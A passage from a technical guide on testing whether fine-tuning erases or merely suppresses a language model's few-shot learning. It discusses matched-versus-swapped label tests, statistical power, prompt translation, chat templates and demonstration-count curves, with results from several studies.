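| MLPs frozen | 0.656 | 0.381 | 0.275 | 0.206 to 0.346 |
| All weights trained | 0.623 | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.115 to 0.260 |
| All weights trained, with attention objective | 0.692 | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.292 to 0.413 |

None of the intervals includes zero, so every copy still learned from its demonstrations. Ordinary full fine-tuning seems to have weakened the ability by more than a third, but this is less certain because its interval overlaps the base model's. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the means is statistically significant, so a better test is an interval for the difference itself, which He and Hu do not report. A rough calculation from their figures, treating the two results as independent, gives a drop of 0.118, with an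 interval from about 0.01 to 0.22.

If the models saw the same episodes, a paired analysis would probably narrow that range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference between two models question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. However, He and Hu's table allows four comparisons with the base model, which makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies Holm's correction for this. The correction requires the smallest of four p-values to be below 0.0125, and here it is about 0.026. The drop is plausible but needs replication.

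The drop is also hard to attribute to particular weights. Freezing attention kept the gap at the base model's level, as expected if the damage were in the heads that compare demonstrations. But the copy with frozen MLPs also kept most of its gap, even though its attention was trained.

The intervals account only for variation from the choice of episodes, and He and Hu trained most of their models once. When they trained one variant with three random seeds, it scored 0.313, 0.367 and 0.429 on the same 240 MMLU questions, so a second run of full fine-tuning could easily give a different gap.

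The choice of labels affected the gap more than the fine-tuning did. The results above use the labels "A" and "B". On 240 episodes with "X" and "Y", the base model's gap was 0.537, and with "foo" and "bar" it was 0.304. He and Hu ran these extra pairs only on the base model. An investigator should run several pairs on both models and compare their gaps for each pair.

### Attention is a poor substitute

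Running the three prompts takes time. An alternative is to check whether the model's attention changes when the labels change, which would seem to show that the model is reacting to its demonstrations. He and Hu tested how reliable this inference is, using the copy with the extra training objective.

Their attention measure compares matched and swapped prompts. For each head in layers 8 to 16, it takes the attention shares at the last token under the two prompts, p and q, and computes the distance between them. The average over heads and prompts is the score. Since

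‖p − q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − 2p·q ≤ 2,

the score cannot exceed √2, or about 1.414. It reaches this ceiling only if every head puts all its attention on one token under the matched prompt and on a different one under the swapped prompt.

The extra objective rewarded the model for a high score, and the score rose from 0.516 to 1.413. He and Hu also measured the matched-minus-swapped gap on a multiple-choice question-answering probe, where it stayed near zero throughout training and ended at −0.010. Accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 0.371 to 0.279, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

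The model had learned to move its attention, but not to useful tokens. The token that received the most attention was a label 58% of the time in the base model and 26% of the time after the training, when heads more often attended to punctuation, formatting or other words in the demonstrations. The objective could not favour the labels because any two different tokens give the same distance.

| Model | Attention score | Gap, arbitrary labels | Gap, question answering | MMLU |
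|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.516 | 0.306 | not reported | 0.371 |
| Attention frozen | 0.492 | 0.302 | 0.025 | 0.338 |
| MLPs frozen | 0.482 | 0.275 | 0.005 | 0.342 |
| All weights trained | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.035 | 0.375 |
| All weights trained, with attention objective | 1.413 | 0.352 | −0.010 | 0.279 |

However, the question-answering gap was near zero in every copy, and He and Hu give no figure for the base model. If the base model also could not learn this task from four demonstrations, the probe could not have detected any benefit or harm from the attention training. On the arbitrary labels, where the base model had a clear gap, the copy with the attention objective had the largest gap of all, and its interval lies entirely above that of ordinary full fine-tuning. He and Hu's evidence therefore does not show that the attention training failed to preserve few-shot ability, but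 it does show that a model can have a nearly perfect attention score with no measurable learning on one task and a large loss of general knowledge.

He and Hu still consider attention measures informative for models not trained to satisfy them. Their other three copies offer little support for this. The copy with the smallest gap on arbitrary labels had the attention score closest to the base model's, although the three scores differ by no more than noise.

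### Ways to get a false result

A scorer can record a change of output format as a loss of ability. If a model writes "The review is positive" and the scorer accepts only "positive", the answer counts as wrong. The investigator should count three outcomes separately: the correct label, the other label, and anything else. The third category can be large. It would contain most of the trivia answers that Wang and colleagues got from mT5 after entailment training. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) found similar behaviour in Llama-2 models fine-tuned on classification, which printed class labels on generation tasks and scored almost zero. All the prompts in that study began with "###", which may have led the models to treat other tasks as the one they were trained on. The investigator can test this separately by changing the prompt format.

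Comparing only the label probabilities, as He and Hu did, avoids this problem but measures something that users never see. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities were a poor guide to what instruction-tuned models wrote. In the experiments of Dierking and colleagues, some fine-tuned models no longer chose the option that matched a requested view but could still argue for that view in their own words. That ability declined only with further training. It is best to report scores for both label probabilities and written answers.

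The prompt template can also favour one of the models. Sorensen and colleagues tried every instruction-tuned model on the base model's plain template and on two chat-style templates, and kept the best result. This gave the tuned models an advantage, which makes the reported losses more convincing.

If an investigator reports only the difference between scores with and without demonstrations, a higher score without them can look like a loss of few-shot ability. In the humanities experiment of Lee and colleagues, the benefit of demonstrations shrank partly because the fine-tuned model scored lower with them and partly because it scored higher without them. A lower score without demonstrations can also look like a gain in few-shot ability. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics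 problems, instruction-tuned models did worse than base models when told to reason step by step without demonstrations, and caught up only when given demonstrations. Part of their gain from demonstrations therefore only made up for their lower scores without them.

Some models gain nothing from demonstrations because they do not need them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples rarely improved the reasoning of strong recent models and mainly aligned the format of their answers. The matched-minus-swapped gap on arbitrary labels avoids both problems because it does not use the score without demonstrations, and models can learn the labels only from the demonstrations.

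A test can only show that fine-tuning removed few-shot ability if the base model had that ability. GPT2-XL and GPT-J-6B, two older models, were close to guessing when *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) gave them labels unrelated to the task. LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% on sentiment classification with "A" and "B" as labels and eight demonstrations per class. A fine-tuned GPT-J would show a zero gap on this task, but so would the original. He and Hu dropped GSM8K from their main evidence because the base model got every answer wrong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), which compares normal and flipped labels in LLaMA and Falcon models, greys out every result where the model did not clearly beat guessing with the normal labels.

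The investigator should keep only the tasks on which the base model has a clear gap, and should choose them on different episodes from the final comparison. Otherwise some tasks will be kept because the base model got lucky on them, and the fine-tuned model will seem to have declined even if its few-shot ability hasn't changed.

The result can also depend on which demonstrations the prompt contains and in what order. With three demonstrations, *OptiSeq* (2025) found that accuracy varied across the possible orders by about 17 points in text classification and 12 in generating sequences of API calls. Both differences are larger than the change in He and Hu's matched accuracy after full fine-tuning, which was less than five points. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether one demonstration was better than none depended heavily on which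 one they chose. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), adding demonstrations reduced the effect of order on classification tasks but increased it on reasoning tasks.

A single fixed prompt is therefore a poor basis for comparing two models. The investigator should draw new demonstrations in a new random order for every episode and give both models the same draws. *Order Matters* (2025) reorders a fixed set of examples, then separately changes the set while sorting it by a fixed rule. The investigator can do the same to find out whether the order or the choice of examples matters more. If several test inputs share one set of demonstrations, their results are not independent, so the analysis has to treat them as a cluster or the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

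With more episodes, the test can detect a smaller drop. If results vary as much as they did in He and Hu's experiment, and the two models' results are independent, detecting a drop of 0.118 four times out of five takes about 750 episodes per model. With 100 episodes, the drop would have to be about 0.32 to be detected as often, which is more than the base model's entire gap.

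## Change the prompt and keep the task

A fall in the matched-minus-swapped gap shows a loss only for the kind of prompt tested. The same model may do better on the same task if the prompt looks unlike the fine-tuning data. After English entailment training, for example, a German prompt may not trigger the learned tendency to answer "True" or "False". Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so any ability that returns was still in the model after fine-tuning.

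A prompt's appearance is evidence about its task. In the earlier invented example, the model with the shifted prior still favoured entailment by 100 to 1 after four demonstrations. Suppose the investigator changes the layout to one that is 1,000 times more likely in a sentiment prompt than in an entailment prompt. The odds become 10 to 1 for sentiment, and the probability of "positive" rises from 0.009 to about 0.82.

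Palit and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues for the claim that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same work among analyses suggesting that some declines reflect how a model accesses the knowledge it retained. Both citations are brief and don't include the size of the recovery or how Kotha and colleagues measured it.

### Subtract the cost of the new prompt

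A new prompt may be harder for any model, so the investigator gives the old and new prompts to both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Let B and F be the gaps of the base and fine-tuned models on the old prompt, and B′ and F′ their gaps on the new one. The share of the loss that the new prompt recovers is

1 − (B′ − F′) / (B − F).

The numbers below are invented. The task is to sort film reviews under arbitrary labels, and fine-tuning has cut the gap from 0.60 to 0.10.

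| Prompt | Base model's gap | Fine-tuned model's gap | Remaining loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | |
| German translation | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 90% |
| New label words | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Reviews in a letter code | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 98% |

Translating the prompt into German lowers the base model's score by 0.15, presumably because it reads German less well. Ignoring this drop makes the recovery look smaller than it is. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) defines a recovery rate that measures how far a score has moved from the worse model's level to the better one's. The formula gives (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.50, or 60%, for the German prompt, because it compares the new score with the base model's score on the old prompt.

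The last row shows how the correction can mislead. Neither model can decode the coded reviews, so the two barely differ and the formula gives a nearly complete recovery. The investigator should count a recovery only if the base model keeps a clear gap on the new prompt and the fine-tuned model's gap has risen.

The correction also adds noise because it combines four measurements. If results vary as much as they did in He and Hu's experiment and the four gaps are independent, 480 episodes per gap give a margin of error of about ±0.15 on the recovered amount. He and Hu measured a drop of 0.118. Detecting a full recovery of that drop four times out of five would take about 1,500 episodes per model and prompt. Using the same reviews in every version should reduce this number.

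### Translate the prompt and map the answer back

The investigator picks a language that the base model handles well but that does not appear in the fine-tuning data. A person or a separate translation system translates the whole prompt, including the instruction, the demonstrations, the new input and field names such as "Review". Someone checks that each translated review still expresses the same opinion. For classification, a table fixed in advance maps each answer to the original label, so "positiv" counts as "positive". For longer answers, the same system translates the output of both models into English before scoring.

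Translating only the input may change the prompt too little. Tang, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. They then gave the models descriptions in other languages, inside an English template that asked for an answer in the language of the description. The base models used the requested language in 77.3% of cases and the fine-tuned models in 1.9%. The new skill still carried over in part, as fine-tuning cut the average error by 54% on English descriptions and by 30% on the others.

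The fine-tuned models may have lost the ability to answer in other languages, or the English template may have resembled the training data closely enough to keep them answering in English. A fully translated prompt could help separate these explanations. Tang, Hua and colleagues propose having the base model read the fine-tuned model's answer and write the final one, which raised the rate of answers in the right language to 73.7%. Because the base model wrote those final answers, the improvement is not evidence that the fine-tuned model kept the ability.

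English-only fine-tuning can also suppress the language that the investigator translates into. In a bilingual transformer that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on one language, the output changed long before the underlying representations did. A failure in German could reflect the model's weaker German even if its few-shot ability is intact, so several languages are worth trying.

### Replace chat markup with plain text

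Developers usually train chat models on conversations in a fixed template, with special markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. To test whether the template hides an ability, the investigator removes the markers and any standing instructions, writes the demonstrations as one continuous document and ends it where the next answer should begin. The resulting prompt resembles the text used to pretrain the base model.

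The base model serves as a control only in plain text. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given prompts with chat markup. The chat version of the task therefore has no meaningful base score, so the investigator compares the fine-tuned model's results in both formats with the base model's result in plain text. Plain text may lower the fine-tuned model's score because the format is unfamiliar, which would make the recovery look smaller than it is. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends plain text for comparing chat models with base models. Dropping the template made its method for detecting related models 1 to 3% more accurate, but this gain was smaller than the spread of the results.

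The clearest evidence on markup comes from a retrieval test in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024). Wang, Bai and colleagues asked eight open models and their base versions to find a sentence hidden in irrelevant text. They ran 400 tests per model, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence. Recall is the share of the sentence's key words that appeared in the answer. The averages below are calculated from their figures for each model.

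| Model and prompt | Average recall, eight models | Recall, most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 98.0% | 100% |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 94.9% | 84.7% |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 98.8% | 99.3% |

All eight tuned models did better without the template, so instruction tuning had left most of their ability to retrieve text intact, and the template interfered with it. One base model scored only 86.9%, which lowers the base average. Without that model and its tuned version, the tuned models score 4.9 points below their base models with the template and 0.7 points below in plain text, so removing the template recovers about 85% of the loss.

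Wang, Bai and colleagues found that the template shifted attention from the user's text to the assistant's. When they increased attention to the user's text in Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template, so the shift probably explains only part of the loss. They attribute the bias to training on conversations in which the model could answer from its own knowledge. Demonstrations are usually in the user's text too, so the same bias could weaken few-shot learning, but the recall test involved finding a sentence, which is much easier than inferring a task from examples.

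*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a test closer to few-shot learning, in which applying the chat template lowered one-shot accuracy on mathematics problems for all six models. Showing that fine-tuning had hidden an ability would require comparing each model with its base version.

Some models do best with a format closer to the chat data. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested 15 instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 88.5% without demonstrations and 67.7% with two solved examples in the same message as the question. The loss ranged from 10 to 51 points across four wordings of the instruction. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of the conversation, Llama's average accuracy over the four wordings rose from 67% to 89%, while Falcon3-3B's barely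 changed.

An investigator who had tried only the format without chat turns would have concluded that demonstrations harm Llama-3.2-3B. Chat turns removed the harm but left accuracy about the same as without demonstrations, so there is no sign that the model learned from the examples. A matched-minus-swapped test in both formats would show whether it did. Li and Ni did not test the base models, and they compared the formats on only four models and one benchmark.

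Their results also support reporting each format separately. In 16 pairs of models, the model that did better without demonstrations did worse with two. Averaging the two settings put one model ahead in 15 of those pairs, which hid the reversal. An average over prompt formats could likewise hide a recovery that occurs in only one format.

### Change the labels or the answer format

In many tasks, the symbols can change while the rule stays the same. One task in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) is to copy the marked word from a list. Some versions mark the word with a hash sign, an asterisk or brackets, and others put "keep" before it and "ignore" before the other words.

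To change the prompt while keeping the task, the investigator lists the features that the fine-tuning prompts share, such as label words, field names, opening symbols and answer length. The investigator then changes these features one at a time, and finally all together, using a fixed table to map the new answers to the old ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues took a similar precaution with models fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of conversations built from a few fixed templates. Their usual test prompts resembled those templates, so they used simpler wording for these models.

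Supplying the first words of the answer can also affect the result. The prompt in the retrieval test normally did this, and when Wang, Bai and colleagues left those words out, recall in the most affected model fell further, from 84.7% to 72.0% with the chat template. An investigator can supply an opening such as "The sentiment is", provided that both models get it and it doesn't reveal the answer.

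The investigator can also recast the task in the format that the fine-tuned model still uses, for example by following each review with the claim "The reviewer liked the film" and asking for "True" or "False". A model that responds to everything in those words can then answer correctly. But this makes the task very similar to entailment, so success may come from the skill that fine-tuning taught, and testing the base model cannot show whether it does.

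Changing the input may not be enough if the model has learned to answer in one format whatever it reads. The trivia questions that mT5 answered with "True" and "False" looked nothing like its entailment data. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) explain why in an earlier version of that study, *Preserving In-Context Learning Ability in Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Nearly all the training answers share a format, so each update pushes the model towards that format regardless of the input. To test this, they shuffled the labels in a copy of the entailment data, leaving only the format to learn. At the start of training, the updates from the real and the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 500 steps, the similarity was about 0.3.

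Wang, Si and colleagues used this finding to keep the model's weights from learning the format. They first trained a prefix, a short series of learned vectors placed before each input, while the model stayed frozen. Then they froze the prefix, trained the model with it in place, and removed it for other tasks. The table shows scores with four demonstrations after entailment training, on the same measures as before.

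| Task | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a trained prefix, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 |
| WebQuestions | 13.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| English to German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| English to Romanian | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| XSum | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Accuracy on entailment was about the same with both methods, 92.1% and 92.8%. With a random, untrained prefix, the model scored only 0.8% on TriviaQA with one demonstration, compared with 17.6% for the trained prefix. The prefix seems to help only if it has learned the format before the model's own training begins. The method prevented a loss of few-shot ability and did not reverse one, but it suggests that removing a feature of the prompt can bring the ability back if the habit learned in training depends on that feature. A habit that applies to every input will remain after the prompt changes.

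Even adding meaningless text to the instruction may be enough to restore performance. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on a sequence of tasks and, for each task, sampled 100 questions that it had answered correctly before but now got wrong. They searched automatically for a meaningless string of characters that would restore the correct reasoning when added to the instruction, and report that the model could recover its original performance.

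An advantage of this design is that the string doesn't describe the task. But the questions were chosen because the model failed them, and it will answer some of them correctly after any change to the prompt, so an investigator should also try random strings. The search tunes the string to the model, so in principle it could find one that steers a model towards answers it never knew. Running the same search on a never-trained control would reveal this.

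### How far recovery and failure count

If the fine-tuned model regains its matched-minus-swapped gap on a new prompt, its few-shot ability survived for that family of prompts. A recovery on German film reviews is weak evidence about English summaries, but it shows that fine-tuning didn't overwrite the sentiment function and that the model can still use demonstrations in at least one format. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning shifted the task prior, because chat markup might instead reduce attention to the demonstrations. The investigator also has to measure the gap again on the new prompt, since a translation that names the task could restore the answers even if the model ignores the examples.

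A failure is much weaker evidence, because the new prompt may be too hard or may still resemble the training data. The base model's score will show only whether the prompt is too hard. If the fine-tuned model replies "True" to a German review, the training habit is still active, and the prompt has not yet tested whether the few-shot ability remains. If it uses the two sentiment labels but chooses between them at random, it is more plausible that fine-tuning overwrote the function. Failures across several languages and formats make erasure more likely, but they can't prove it, because the investigator can try only a few of the possible prompts.

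## Add more examples to the prompt

Changing the prompt can remove the cue that triggers the fine-tuned task, while adding demonstrations leaves the cue in place but may outweigh it. To test this, the investigator keeps the wording fixed, raises the number of demonstrations from none to several hundred, and compares the fine-tuned model's accuracy at each number with the base model's.

### How demonstrations shift the odds

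Suppose the base model assigns even odds to sentiment classification and entailment before any demonstrations, and entailment training lowers the odds of sentiment classification to 1:1000. Suppose also that each labelled review is four times as probable if the task is sentiment classification as if it is entailment. By Bayes' rule, each review multiplies the odds of sentiment classification by 4. Four reviews raise the odds to 256:1000, and a fifth raises them to 1024:1000, slightly better than even.

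If each review is only twice as probable under the sentiment task, the model needs ten of them, because 2¹⁰ is also 1024. If the factor falls to 1, the reviews carry no information about the task, so adding more doesn't change the odds. The table gives the probability of the sentiment task in each case.

| Demonstrations | Base model (1:1, factor 4) | Displaced curve (1:1000, factor 4) | Flatter curve (1:1000, factor 2) | Flat curve (1:1000, factor 1) |
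|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| 15 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.001 |

A shifted prior moves the curve about five demonstrations to the right without changing its shape. If fine-tuning has also made each demonstration less informative, the curve rises more slowly.

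You can't tell these cases apart from a score at a single number of demonstrations. A model that gives sentiment a probability of 0.03 after five reviews might have started with prior odds of 1:1000 and doubled them with each review, or started at 1:32,000 and quadrupled them. After ten reviews, the probability would be 0.51 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. Jiang and colleagues found that five-shot scores fell further than zero-shot scores, but they measured only two points on the curve.

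### Reading the curve

The curve also has a ceiling. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fit curves with a formula that includes it. In a version with two tasks, the probability of the correct answer after n demonstrations is

(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w₁ = ρ₁ · P₁^(Kn) and w₂ = ρ₂ · P₂^(Kn).

P₁ is the probability of the correct answer under the demonstrated task, and P₂ is its probability under the rival task. ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors of the two tasks, and K measures how efficiently the model uses each demonstration. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the demonstrated task over the rival by (P₁/P₂)^K. With P₁ = 0.8 and P₂ = 0.2, the factor is 4 if K is 1, 2 if K is 0.5, and 1 if K is 0. When K is above 0, the probability of the correct answer approaches P₁ as the number of demonstrations, n, grows.

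The three explanations of a lost ability affect different parts of this formula. A shifted prior changes ρ₁ and ρ₂, which delays the rise. Damage to the model's ability to read demonstrations lowers K, which slows the rise but doesn't change the ceiling. An overwritten task function lowers P₁, which lowers the ceiling and makes each demonstration less informative. For example, if P₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the factor falls from 4 to 2.

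A flat curve can mean that K is zero, that P₁ has fallen to P₂, or that the model had nothing to gain from the examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, two small models that gained almost nothing from correct demonstrations did gain when they had to learn flipped labels. The investigator should therefore look for a flat curve only on tasks where the base model's curve rises.

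Measuring the whole curve can take little compute, because a language model predicts every token of its input from the tokens before it. A single prompt with 200 demonstrations yields a prediction for each label, after 0, 1, 2 and up to 199 demonstrations. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth measured curves this way in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, averaging over as many as 500 random sets of demonstrations. Accuracy soon stopped rising while the probability of the correct label kept improving, so plotting only accuracy may miss later improvement.

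### Curves before and after fine-tuning

Arora and colleagues compared curves before and after fine-tuning in a setting where they knew the true prior. They trained small transformers on text from five artificial grammars in equal proportions, then fine-tuned them on one of the five. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning moved the fitted prior sharply towards that grammar but left the models' knowledge of each grammar largely unchanged. This corresponds to a shifted curve. Direct preference optimization lowered the probabilities within all the grammars, including the favoured one, and changed the shape of the curves.

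Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model started with a lower prior for behaviours that instruction tuning discourages, but with enough demonstrations its estimated probability of the task levelled off near its maximum, as the base model's did. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them.

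The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the prior is a parameter of a formula fitted to the curve. On seven instruction-tuned models, three formulas with no Bayesian interpretation fitted about as well, with average errors of 0.160 to 0.168, compared with 0.163 for the Bayesian one. In the artificial-grammar models, the Bayesian formula extrapolated better from the first 5% of each curve, with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

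Experiments with flipped labels are a harsher test, because the demonstrations contradict what the model already knows about the labels. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when they flipped every label in 16 demonstrations per class. Reversing all its answers would have given it 9.7%. The GPT-3 models, with up to 175 billion parameters, fell to about chance but not clearly below it. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that larger Llama models also overrode their biases more easily than smaller ones, in both the original and the chat versions.

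These studies tested flipped labels with a fixed number of demonstrations. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, but at a single number of demonstrations, the tuned model's failure to follow flipped labels could reflect either a stronger prior or weaker evidence from each demonstration.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version with one to eight examples in the prompt. The table gives matched accuracy minus swapped accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the published figures. Of the five two-label tasks, two cover film reviews, two cover paraphrases and one covers hate speech.

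| Task | Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Base | 4.2 | 6.5 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Instruction-tuned | 5.5 | 15.9 | 23.9 | 45.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Base | 0.3 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 51.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Instruction-tuned | 4.9 | 14.5 | 26.1 | 45.3 |
| Average of five two-label tasks | Base | −3.8 | 2.9 | 15.7 | 36.0 |
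| Average of five two-label tasks | Instruction-tuned | 2.2 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 26.0 |

On average, the tuned model's gap was larger with one or two demonstrations and smaller with four or eight. This looks more like a flatter curve than one shifted to start later. However, the prompts told the model to classify each review as POS or NEG, and instruction tuning trains a model to follow such instructions even when the demonstrations contradict them. Arbitrary labels would remove that conflict. The gaps were still growing at eight demonstrations, so the table doesn't show where either curve levels off.

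Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't flip their labels. That conclusion is too strong for the base model, which scored 37.4% on SST-2 after eight flipped demonstrations. It therefore followed the flipped labels about 63% of the time. The paper's main measure, the share of answers that match both the true label and its opposite, is zero by definition.

Kossen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Falcon models. On SST-2, randomizing the labels in a prompt filled with demonstrations lowered the average log-probability of the correct label by 0.20 in Falcon 7B and 0.13 in its instruction-tuned version. The drops were 0.34 in Falcon 40B and 0.25 in its tuned version. The tuned models seem to have depended less on the labels in their demonstrations.

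Further training can also make a model more responsive to demonstrations. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) further trained instruction-tuned models on tasks whose labels had been replaced with arbitrary symbols. When the labels in the demonstrations were flipped, the instruction-tuned models had matched them well below the rate of random guessing. Symbol tuning raised their accuracy to that rate or slightly above, although it included no flipped labels.

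### Diminishing returns

In practice, the gains from adding demonstrations shrink, although the simple calculation assumes that the hundredth counts as much as the first. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave three Qwen3 base models up to 32 demonstrations of a task that requires tracking positions on a grid, and accuracy rose and then gradually leveled off.

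Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build this into the formula for the odds. A model that has already read many demonstrations finds the next one less surprising, so it learns less from it. They assume that the evidence per demonstration declines as a power of the number already read. Adding it up gives

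ln(odds) = b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how fast the returns diminish. The odds become even at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). If α is 0, this is the earlier calculation. The table shows what happens if γ stays at ln 4, so that the first demonstration still multiplies the odds by 4.

| Prior odds | Demonstrations needed, α = 0 | Demonstrations needed, α = 0.5 |
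|---|---|---|
| 1:1000 | 5 | 25 |
| 1:1,000,000 | 10 | 99 |

When each added demonstration has less effect than the last, overcoming a moderate shift in the prior can take far more demonstrations than a short prompt contains. The shift also changes the curve's shape when the curve is plotted against the number of demonstrations, N. The investigator can estimate α from the base model and plot both curves against N^(1−α), where a shifted prior should again move the curve sideways without changing its shape.

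Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations. They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which they argue changes the prior. On sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and outlook, steering moved the curves left or right, as a changed prior should. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

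Llama-3.1-70B learned the personality behaviours from only a few demonstrations. It needed substantially more on another of their tasks, sentiment in financial news with the three labels permuted, and the correlation there was 0.96.

This is good evidence that changing the prior shifts the curve, although the formula has four fitted parameters, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. Bigelow and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show whether the tuning changed the prior.

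### Demonstrations that aren't independent

The calculation also treats each demonstration as separate evidence, although Xie and colleagues point out that the demonstrations in a prompt are dependent under the pretraining distribution. In their proof, longer demonstrations carry more information, while the information lost at each jump between demonstrations stays bounded. Lengthening the demonstrations may therefore help when the curve is flat. In the artificial-grammar models of Arora and colleagues, longer demonstrations roughly increased K.

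The order of the demonstrations also affects predictions. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normally labelled and flipped demonstrations, with the normal ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. A model that weighted every demonstration equally would make the same predictions in all three arrangements. In almost all cases the predictions differed, and they leaned towards the labels that came last. Krishna Kumar also cites Falck and colleagues (2024) for the finding that in-context learning violates Bayesian consistency.

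A strong prior may also have an effect that adding examples never fully removes. When Kossen and colleagues filled the context window with flipped demonstrations, LLaMA and Falcon models followed the flipped labels better than chance but remained less certain than with normal labels, and the difference had stopped shrinking. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but not in the end. The models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones.

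According to Krishna Kumar, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that smaller models struggled to override label meanings even with hundreds of demonstrations. So if a fine-tuned model's curve levels off below the base model's, the model may still have its task function, suppressed by a prior that demonstrations can't fully overcome.

### Problems with long prompts

Arora and colleagues used only the first 90% of each model's context window because many of the models got worse near the end. In their direct comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B got worse in this way. If the investigator compares the base and fine-tuned models only at the longest prompts, the base model's decline can close the gap even though the fine-tuned model has recovered nothing. The investigator should therefore use the base model's best score as the reference and end the comparison where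 that model's score begins to fall.

Software can also shorten a prompt without warning. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) limited prompts for two Llama 3 models to 7,000 tokens, so some of its "128-shot" prompts contained fewer demonstrations. Krishna Kumar cut prompts to 2,048 tokens from the left, which could remove the instruction and the earliest demonstrations from prompts with long reviews. With correct labels on IMDB, Mistral 7B scored 90.9% with four demonstrations and 76.0% with eight, possibly because of truncation. The investigator should count the demonstrations that reach the model.

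The mix of labels also matters. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes how demonstrated labels can override the meaning of the text in few-shot classification. If most of the demonstrations are positive, a model may answer "positive" regardless of the review's content, and its accuracy would then depend on how many of the test reviews are positive. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) balanced the labels in its prompts where possible, so that a gain could not come from a change in how often the model gave each answer. It also used the same instruction however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

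### When the prompt teaches the task again

If a fine-tuned model fails with 5 demonstrations but succeeds with 200, the extra demonstrations may have outweighed a shifted prior, or the model may have learned the task from scratch using the prompt.

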